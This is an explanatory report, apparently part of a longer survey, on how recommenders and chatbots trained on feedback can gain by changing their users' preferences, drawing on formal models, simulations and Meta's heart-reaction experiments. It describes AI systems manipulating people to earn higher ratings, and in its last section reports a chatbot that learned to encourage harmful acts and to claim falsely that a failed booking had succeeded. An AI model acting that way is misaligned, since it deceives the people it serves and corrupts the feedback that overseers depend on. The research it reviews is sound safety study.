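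## Why a system can gain by changing the people who reward it

In most of the exposure experiments, the researchers fixed the AI's behaviour in advance, so the AI gained nothing when participants' views changed. A system in training can gain from such changes. Researchers have studied how this happens mainly with formal models and simulations.

Suppose a news service trains its recommender to predict which article each reader will click. The recommender is right 90% of the time for sports fans and 40% of the time for readers with varied interests. If the two groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 65%. It could improve by learning more about the varied readers. It could also reach 90% by showing them so much sport that they either leave or become sports fans.

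*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes of this kind. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's outputs cause in its inputs, including its users. Driving readers away is a composition change, and making them fonder of sport is a judgment change. Such shifts can be desirable. People install a collision alarm so that drivers will brake in time, which makes the alarm's predictions false. The news service, however, wanted better predictions about the readers it had, and an accuracy score does not show whether the predictions improved or the readership became easier to predict.

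Krueger and colleagues say a system has an incentive for any behaviour that would raise its score. The incentive is hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender that learns from each click separately does not learn how today's article affects whether a reader leaves next week. The danger is that a developer may change the training method for an unrelated reason and reveal the incentive to the learner without noticing.

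### Tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests, each with a shortcut that worsens performance now but improves it later. In one, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the square of each error. Guessing zero for both is best for the current step. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. If that other number normally has a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and reduces it by 1 on the next step. The program passes if it doesn't use the shortcut, because it is meant to guess the numbers well, not make them easier to guess.

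In the other test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. The table shows its score in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating is like giving up some clicks today to have easier users tomorrow.

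Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Although the scoring was unchanged, many learners now failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each copy still learned only from its current step, but copies that had happened to make the early sacrifice could be ahead when the lowest scorers were replaced.

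Failure also had causes other than selection. A standard method called Q-learning, also set to count only the current round, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. A program that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so it can credit its current choice with a benefit that came from the earlier one. This result appeared only when the researchers gave the program an unusual starting point, and otherwise it always learned to defect.

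The researchers also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers visited more often when the top article interested them more. Readers therefore changed under any recommender, but population-based training made them change more. Accuracy improved sooner, readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only among those that were right more than 60% of the time, perhaps because less accurate ones could not exploit it. It also required settings under which the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

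As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner gives up reward, another benefits. This brought failures in the two small tests close to the ordinary level, with some exceptions in small populations, but it did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation. The researchers think the method is unsuitable for that simulation because the readers in different copies become less alike, so a recommender that suits one set of readers may not suit the next.

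Context swapping is meant to remove the reward for changing people, which differs from rewarding a system for keeping them as they are. Suppose a reader reads a good argument and loses interest in celebrity gossip. A recommender with no incentive either way gains nothing by causing or preventing this change. A recommender rewarded for keeping readers' interests constant would gain by hiding the argument. Krueger and colleagues therefore often prefer a system with no incentive either way to one rewarded for preservation. However, a system with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident.

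### Bob and the conspiracy feed

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, with a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues lets the reward function change. Formally, it is a tuple

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the system can take.
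- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

The system's actions can change the person, and the same step can get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it. The model doesn't specify which version should judge, so a designer has to decide, and that decision can determine what the system learns to do.

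In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more of them. If the system does nothing, he returns to his normal state.

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his ordinary state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

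Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's state at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

The total reward from influence is positive once H exceeds 2, but the best policy must also beat doing nothing, which earns 10 per step, or 10H in total. Influence earns less than inaction over two steps (0 versus 20) but more over three (100 versus 30). A system that maximizes real-time reward over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and the high scores he gives afterwards will be sincere.

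Real-time reward can even favour an action that the person opposes in every state. In another of the paper's examples, a person starts in a state where they give 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence. Influence moves them to a second state, where they still prefer inaction but give it 25 points and influence 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50 points, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the person gives higher scores in the second state. Adding these scores together assumes that a point means the same in both states, and the person's answers alone give no reason to believe that.

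### How scoring by the first preferences locks them in

A designer might instead score every step by the reward function Bob had at the start. This works well if he starts in his ordinary state. Conspiracy content then scores −100 whatever he comes to think of it, so the system doesn't change his views.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the same rule keeps him one. The system now always scores conspiracy content 100 and inaction −100. Suppose a friend later persuades Bob to give up the theories. He would now give another conspiracy video −100, but the system still scores it 100 and shows it to him, which turns him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the reward model may not free him, because if the developer collects new feedback while he is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy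 videos.

Lock-in can occur without extreme content. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related concern about whole societies. Values change between generations and after sudden shifts in circumstances, so a system tied closely to people's past preferences serves them less and less well. That can happen even if the system influences no one, but lock-in could also slow the change in values.

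Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one would not make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each step −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

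### What a shorter horizon prevents

The horizon is how far into the future a system is trained to maximize reward. With a horizon of two steps, the real-time system leaves Bob alone because there is too little time to recover the initial loss. A short horizon can also rule out some kinds of influence entirely. If it takes twenty conversations to make someone dependent on a chatbot, a system that trains on episodes of five conversations cannot do so during training.

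However, a system with a short horizon ignores delayed harms as well as delayed gains. Clickbait earns a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. A system that counts only the next click will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. This was one reason YouTube tried longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to include the effects of lost trust might also be long enough for a recommender to gain from getting users into a habit.

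Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example in which influence earns more than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third, and one point less in each step after that.

| Steps counted | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
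| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer could remove the incentive at a ten-step horizon by shortening the horizon to five steps or lengthening it to twenty. Lengthening a five-step horizon to ten would create the incentive.

If the benefit of influence lasts, lengthening the horizon does not remove the system's incentive to influence the person. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which the person has two possible reward functions, outcomes are certain and the change from one function to the other is permanent. If the average real-time reward per step is higher after the change than the system could ever achieve without it, influence is the best policy at every sufficiently long horizon. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points at first and then gains one extra point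 per step makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

A system's horizon can be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how much it expected the viewer to watch in the whole session. The recommender looked short-sighted because it picked one video at a time, but the total also depends on the videos that follow. If the company repeatedly retrains such a recommender on the sessions it produces, and the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will converge on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. In practice, poor predictions, changing audiences and later filtering of the recommendations may weaken this effect.

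Standard RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, but even this can reward a system for influencing the rater. The rater scores a reply after reading it, so flattery or a confident tone can raise the score by changing what the rater thinks of that reply.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. The table shows how each rule would apply to Bob and why it fails or forbids too much.

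| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The system influences him if the horizon is three steps or more | It rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | The system influences him even over one step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
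| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | He stays as he started | It can lock in early preferences, or make Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system leaves him alone | It can still make Derek a poet, and does not aim to improve on how people would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | The system leaves him alone | It rules out helpful influence too |
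| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | The system leaves him alone if he is in his ordinary state, but feeds him conspiracies if he is already a theorist | It chooses clickbait and cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | It depends on the version chosen | The designer must know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | The system leaves him alone | It often permits only inaction |

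The last rule, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

Here EU_θ is the expected total score according to the person in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that the system could not improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The rule allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both of them, like Taylor now, prefer either career to staying undecided. The rule therefore lets the system encourage either one.

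Agreement like this is probably rare. A single version of the person who prefers inaction can veto a policy, so a tutor could not push a reluctant pupil who would later be grateful. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action, developers should consider whether to build it.

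All these comparisons are also harder to make outside the examples. The last rule and both rules that refer to the person's natural development need a definition of inaction. For a chatbot, inaction might mean giving no reply, a neutral reply or not existing at all, and each would give a different baseline for how the person would have changed.

### Whether training would find such influence

Even if the arithmetic is right, it may not matter in practice. It describes the best possible policy, but training reinforces only replies that the chatbot tries and that are credited with reward. A chatbot could learn to get more hearts later by making users fonder of praise only if it tried the right replies often enough, users changed within its horizon, and the gain stood out from everything else that affects hearts. Standard RLHF does not credit a reply with later hearts.

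The evidence partly supports this view. Ordinary algorithms passed the tests by Krueger and colleagues, who acknowledge that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because other behaviour earns more reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples to show that each rule can fail, not to estimate how often. They also count an incentive whenever every best policy changes people relative to inaction, even as a side effect, so finding an incentive does not show that training rewarded the change itself. They say it is still an open question whether real recommenders learn to influence people in harmful ways over the long term.

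However, credit can come from outside the main training algorithm, as the population-based experiments showed. If a company runs several versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the one with the most hearts, it selects partly on how each version changed its users, even if every version learned only from single replies. Comparing two or three versions is weak selection, and failures in the experiments were most common in large populations. The sceptic's case is therefore strong for standard RLHF within one round of training, but weaker for systems trained on long interactions or on whether users come back. Chatbots have already learned to manipulate simulated users.

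Another objection is that if Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should give the first video far less than −100. He would have to give it less than −8,900 to make inaction the better choice over 100 steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new interest, the ordinary Bob would have to lower his again, and neither would have a reason to stop.

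### Which changes are legitimate

Most people would object to what happens to Bob, but the reason isn't in the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she assigns a reward of −100 to a nudge and 10 to inaction. A nudge gives her energy, and she then assigns 100 to a nudge and −100 to inaction. The rewards and the rules for how actions change the person are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of the trainer, although some would find it paternalistic.

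Any rule that uses only the scores and the transitions must treat Bob and Diana alike. If influence is wrong for Bob and right for Diana, the rule will misjudge one of them. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs to know something the model leaves out, such as how the change happens or what else the person values.

A person's approval after a nudge is not enough to justify it, because the nudge may have produced that approval. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raised this objection to a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, recounted by Carroll and colleagues, that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off after it. Pettigrew suggested that the person should approve both before and after. This test protects Bob, but it also rules out the nudge from Diana's trainer, because she does not want it while she is tired. Requiring that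 every version of a person prefer a policy to inaction extends Pettigrew's test to longer interactions and is cautious for the same reason.

Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so they try to limit it rather than prevent it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. They argue that a system should not cause lasting conflict between these layers, and that the person should still endorse what happened at the end. They would also limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs.

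The first two conditions would not be enough by themselves. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily, but it learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, and she ends up contentedly eating fast food. Her wants and goals no longer conflict, and she endorses the result, though it would have horrified her at the start. Only a limit on how far the assistant may change her could rule this out, and someone would have to decide where to set it. A strict limit would also stop a therapist's chatbot from helping a patient make a large and welcome change.

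Other proposals look at how the change happens. *SHAPE* (2023) treats influence as acceptable unless some property makes it wrongful, since all communication influences people and much of it benefits them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. It cites an argument that unconscious influence violates autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they want what they want. The biased writing assistants were objectionable by this standard. However, warnings did not stop participants' attitudes from shifting, so awareness does not guarantee protection.

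*Who's in Charge?* (2026) turns the distinction into working criteria for judging whether an AI has distorted a user's values in a conversation. A change of position does not count as distortion if the user has thought the AI's view through and feels that the new position is authentically their own. It also does not count if the AI helps users articulate values they already held, or corrects a factual mistake on which their position depended. Much ordinary learning would therefore not count as distortion. The criteria are easiest to apply when there is a fact to check. When the test is whether a new value feels authentic, Bob might pass it because he has been thoroughly persuaded.

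According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), how to reliably distinguish genuine moral help from subtle manipulation is an open research question. Developers can estimate how far a system shifts people's preferences and penalize the shift, but a penalty based only on the size of the shift would treat Diana's trainer and Bob's feed alike.

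## What happens when model and preferences change each other over many rounds

Bob's feed involved one system whose rules stayed the same. But when a developer retrains a chatbot repeatedly, each version may change the people whose feedback shapes the next one. This loop can settle down, swing back and forth, or end with people wanting something they did not want at the start. Researchers' knowledge of which outcome will happen comes from mathematics and simulations.

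### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a framework for models that change the data they will meet. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

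PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

A version of their coin example shows how the stable forecast can differ from the optimal one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the published forecast. If the forecaster announces 70%, the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining on those flips gives a forecast of 74%, which raises the true rate to 74.8%, and the process settles at a stable forecast of 75%. But if the loss is the squared error, the optimal forecast is about 83%. The coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, so the forecast is too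 high, but the average loss still falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because a 77% coin is easier to predict than a 75% coin.

This is why *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) warns that success in performative prediction means making the population highly predictable, which may conflict with other goals. Stability doesn't show that people are well served either. A feed can be perfectly stable while showing conspiracy videos to Bob, who has come to want them.

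Ordinary retraining is a search for a stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that a developer can check stability by retraining one model on the data it produces. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to compare every possible model on the data each would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

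ε < γ / β.

Here ε is how far the data can move for a given change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes. In the coin example, the distance from 75% shrinks to a fifth of its size each round, from 5 percentage points to 1 and then 0.2.

If the data respond abruptly to the model, there may be no stable model. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen with a navigation app if it sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes slow.

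### Why repeated RLHF may not settle

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, apply this framework to training on human feedback. The reward model is the predictor, and its data are replies from the policy optimized against it. A reward model is stable if another round of labelling and retraining would leave it unchanged. They point out that the convergence guarantee generally does not cover repeated RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy.

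Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that such jumps can happen when several actions are tied for best. Near-ties have a similar effect. Suppose a policy always gives the highest-scoring reply, and two very different replies score 2.000 and 2.001. If retraining raises only the lower score, by 0.002, the policy switches to that reply and users see something completely different.

Xu also proves that entropy regularization, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, removes the jumps at the cost of more random behaviour. The usual RLHF penalty for straying from the starting model can smooth the policy in a similar way. If the starting model gives the two replies equally often and the penalty has weight λ, the best policy gives the first reply with probability

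sigmoid((score of first − score of second) / λ).

With λ = 0.1, changing the gap from −0.001 to +0.001 moves this probability from 49.75% to 50.25%. With λ = 0.0001, the weight Wolf and colleagues used, it moves from almost 0% to almost 100%. Real training may stop well before it reaches the best policy, so the actual change could be smaller. Regularization also helps in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), which proves that repeatedly optimizing a regularized objective converges to a stable policy, under assumptions about how the environment responds.

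Repeated RLHF may still succeed without a guarantee. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds, with a large fixed reward model in place of human labellers. Over the rounds, the learned reward model came closer to the fixed one, and overoptimization decreased but did not disappear. Gains levelled off after about three rounds. The best results came from pooling the labels from every round and restarting the policy from the same initial model each time.

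Pooling works well here because all the labels reflect the same preference. If people's preferences changed between rounds, the pool would mix what they used to want with what they want now.

A training loop can also go wrong when people's preferences do not change, because the policy determines which replies they judge. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a policy that exploits errors in the reward model and so produces data that reinforce those errors. Its remedy adjusts each reply's score for how training on that reply will change the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives a reply 8 points when it is worth 5. Labels on that reply will later lower its score, so the adjusted objective lowers it now.

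In a small simulation, ordinary training first moved towards the best action and then drifted away, while training with the adjustment reached it. Ordinary training was particularly likely to fail in this way when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. This may partly explain why Wolf and colleagues saw improvement instead. Their best method also kept all earlier labels, while the reward model in this simulation learned from only the latest 50 samples.

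Gauthier and colleagues also tested the adjustment on a small language model, using another model in place of human judges. A version that did not require the true preferences to choose replies beat ordinary training in 55% of the comparisons that were not ties (p = 0.03). But 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties, so the benefit was modest.

Looking ahead helps in this setting because later labels correct the reward model. But if replies can change what people want, a policy that looks ahead may also gain by changing the people who give those labels, as it can with a longer horizon.

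### A model in which preferences drift

Wei and colleagues let both the model and users' preferences change. In each round, a generative model produces K outputs and a user chooses one. The developer retrains the model on the chosen outputs, sometimes mixed with reference data from outside the feedback loop. Users' preferences then move towards what the retrained model produces.

Each output x has a list of features φ(x), which might describe its tone or topic. Users have a list of preference weights w, and the score r(x) is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. A user chooses x from the K candidates with probability

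e^(τ r(x)) / (the sum of e^(τ r) over all K candidates).

A higher τ makes users more likely to choose the output with the highest score. With two candidates, the probability of choosing each one follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in scores multiplied by τ.

The model's update rule is

new share of x = (1 − η) × share of x in the reference data + η × c(x),

where c(x) is the probability that a user's choice from the current model's outputs is x, and η is the fraction of training data that comes from users' choices. If η is 1, there is no reference data. The rule for preferences is

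new w = (1 − d) × old w + d × average features of the new model's outputs,

where d is the drift rate. If the new list of weights has a length greater than 1, the model scales it back to 1. With d = 0, preferences would stay fixed. With d = 1, people would want exactly the mix they had just been given.

### Two rounds with two kinds of reply

Suppose a chatbot gives either warm replies (A) or blunt ones (B). The two share no features, so φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1). At the start, 90% of replies are warm, but users slightly prefer blunt ones, with weights of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. Let K = 2, τ = 2 and d = 0.2, with no reference data.

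In the first round, a user sees two warm replies with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, two blunt ones with probability 0.01, and one of each with probability 0.18. A user who sees one of each chooses the warm reply with probability sigmoid(2 × (0.45 − 0.55)) = 0.450. Therefore:

- A's new share is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.450 = 0.891.
- The new weight for A is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.891 = 0.538.
- The new weight for B is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.109 = 0.462.

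Users now prefer warm replies. In the second round, a user who sees one reply of each kind chooses the warm one with probability sigmoid(2 × (0.538 − 0.462)) = 0.538. A's share becomes 0.891² + 2 × 0.891 × 0.109 × 0.538 = 0.898 and grows from then on.

| Rounds completed | A's share | Weight for A | Weight for B | A's share if preferences were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 90.0% |
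| 1 | 89.1% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 89.1% |
| 2 | 89.8% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 91.8% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87.1% |

In the first round, users chose the blunt reply in most comparisons that offered both kinds. But 81% of comparisons offered only warm replies, so this preference had little effect on the training data. Meanwhile, seeing mostly warm replies shifted users' preferences towards them. Once most replies are warm and users also prefer them, nothing in the model reverses the trend, and the share of warm replies approaches 100%.

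With fixed preferences, A's share would instead fall every round, dropping below half in round 23, and B would eventually take over. In both cases, the developer trains on sincere choices and ends up with a chatbot that suits its users' current preferences.

Slower drift can lead to the same result. With a drift rate of 0.01, users still come to prefer warm replies after 14 rounds. By then A's share has fallen only to about 82%, and it then starts to rise again.

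### How one output takes over

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the model's mix of outputs stays constant only if users score everything it still produces equally. One way to meet this condition is for the model to produce a single output and for users to want only that output. Every possible output therefore has a steady state of this kind.

They also prove that a loop starting close enough to one of these points will converge to it, provided no other output has identical features. The combined share of the other outputs shrinks towards zero at least as fast as a geometric sequence. Larger choice sets speed this up because users more often find and choose the kind of output they already favour.

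The proof covers only a narrow range of starting points. With the settings of the two-reply example, it applies only if A starts with a share of nearly 99% and users already want almost nothing but A. The example shows that takeover can also begin far outside that range. Wei and colleagues summarize their result more broadly, saying that an output with an initial advantage eventually dominates. But in the example, A had the advantage in supply and B had it in preference, so we couldn't use that summary to predict which one wins.

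### How reference data can stabilize the loop

Reference data keep supplying outputs that users might otherwise stop seeing. Wei and colleagues prove that if the training data contain enough reference data, the model and preferences settle at the same point wherever they start.

In the two-reply example, suppose the reference data are half warm and half blunt. If the loop settles, the weight for A must equal A's share. Solving the update rules under this condition shows that the loop can settle only at an even split if at least a third of the training data are reference data. If only 10% are, the loop can still settle with either kind of reply at a share of about 93%.

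The general theorem requires much more reference data because it covers the worst case. For τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, it guarantees a single outcome only if fewer than about one training example in ten billion comes from users' choices. When Wei and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator, 10% of the training data came from users' choices, yet runs that began with different preferences ended with similar, nearly even mixes of images. This is encouraging evidence about that system, but it does not follow from the theorem.

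A single outcome is also not necessarily the right one. In the example, users began with a slight preference for blunt replies and ended with an even split because the developer had chosen an even reference set. The developer made the result depend less on early accidents and more on its own choice of reference data.

Wei and colleagues used this influence to protect rare kinds of output. They used an algorithm to find a cheap reference mix that would keep each of four image categories at or above 8% of the output. When this mix made up a third of each training set, all four categories were still above 8% after 20 rounds. An evenly mixed reference set left all four below 8%, even when it made up half of the training data.

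### What the simulations tested

The main experiments used a small image generator and ten categories of picture, including aeroplanes and cats. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, and the researchers used a formula representing users' choices to select 5,000, then retrained the model on them. Without reference data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. Wei and colleagues also tested a second image generator and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained on news articles.

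These runs are better evidence that selection can narrow a model's output than that preferences and output can change each other. The simulated users initially wanted only aeroplanes, so aeroplanes would have taken over even if preferences had been fixed. The drift rate was 0.01, so preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. When Wei and colleagues raised the rate to 0.3, the initially varied images weakened the preference for aeroplanes, and aeroplanes took over more slowly. None of these image runs tested whether drift can change which output wins, as it does in the two-reply example.

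The theory also represents all users by one list of weights, so it cannot show warm replies driving away the people who dislike them, or two groups' preferences drifting in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues suggest adding groups with different preferences as a possible extension.

Most importantly, the model assumes that people come to want more of what they see, and the evidence from people is mixed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes self-fulfilling feedback loops from self-negating ones, in which people's reactions prevent the predicted outcome. Wei and colleagues' drift rule makes the loop self-fulfilling. If users instead tired of whatever was common, the loop would be self-negating. Suppose each round in the two-reply example moved users' weights a fifth of the way towards the opposite of the current mix, so that a mix with 90% warm replies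 (A) moved them towards 0.1 for A and 0.9 for the blunt reply (B). A's share would fall to about 34%, rise again as users tired of blunt replies, and settle at 50%.

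## What chatbots trained on user reactions have learned

The simulations of repeated training used a formula in place of users, but Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. Their reports contain much more about what the chatbots learned than about whether the users changed, because the companies rarely measured that.

### Meta's training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how the company trained a chatbot to earn more of these hearts. The researchers wanted feedback from ordinary users because paid annotators follow a developer's guidelines and may not share users' priorities.

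Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers therefore assembled a million examples in which one reply in ten had a heart, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. When comparing a reply that had a heart with one that didn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because people seldom heart a refusal.

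The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments. The hearts reward was weighted 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

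| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version's gain is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have written many of them. The aggressive version's gain is much more certain, with an interval from 19% to 37%.

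Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages mean little on a reward scale, because only the gaps between scores matter. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the gap is the same for every prompt, an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

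The researchers read samples of the replies to see what had changed. The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. The length of their replies hardly changed.

People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Training on those hearts made the chatbot more likely to say goodbye, even when nobody was leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye every time.

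But goodbyes can explain only a little of the 28% gain in hearts. Even if the added goodbyes earned hearts at the same rate as the earlier ones, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would have produced only about 2% more hearts. Most of the gain probably came from the cheerful tone.

The live test shows that the chatbot learned to get more heart reactions, but not that it changed users' tastes. Users who already liked cheerful replies would also have given more hearts if they simply received more of those replies. Han and colleagues do not report whether the rate of heart reactions changed during the test, or how the three groups would have reacted to identical replies afterwards.

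The mix of conversations may also have changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, so a warmer chatbot could receive more hearts partly by attracting more of these conversations. This can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within these categories.

Meta's reward model had also predicted the results of earlier live tests well. For ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the correlation between the predicted heart rate and the actual change was 0.95. This is good evidence that the model could predict which chatbot would get more hearts, but it doesn't show whether users' standards stayed the same, because each live test compared groups of users over the same period. If everyone had become harder to please, the rates in all the groups would have fallen together.

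### Manipulating simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far a chatbot might go to win approval. In the experiments, language models rather than real people played the users and rated the replies.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers treated especially good ratings as thumbs up and especially bad ones as thumbs down. They trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, then repeated the process with the new version.

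| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Help with a booking | Appearing to succeed, when the booking tool had failed without the user seeing | To claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
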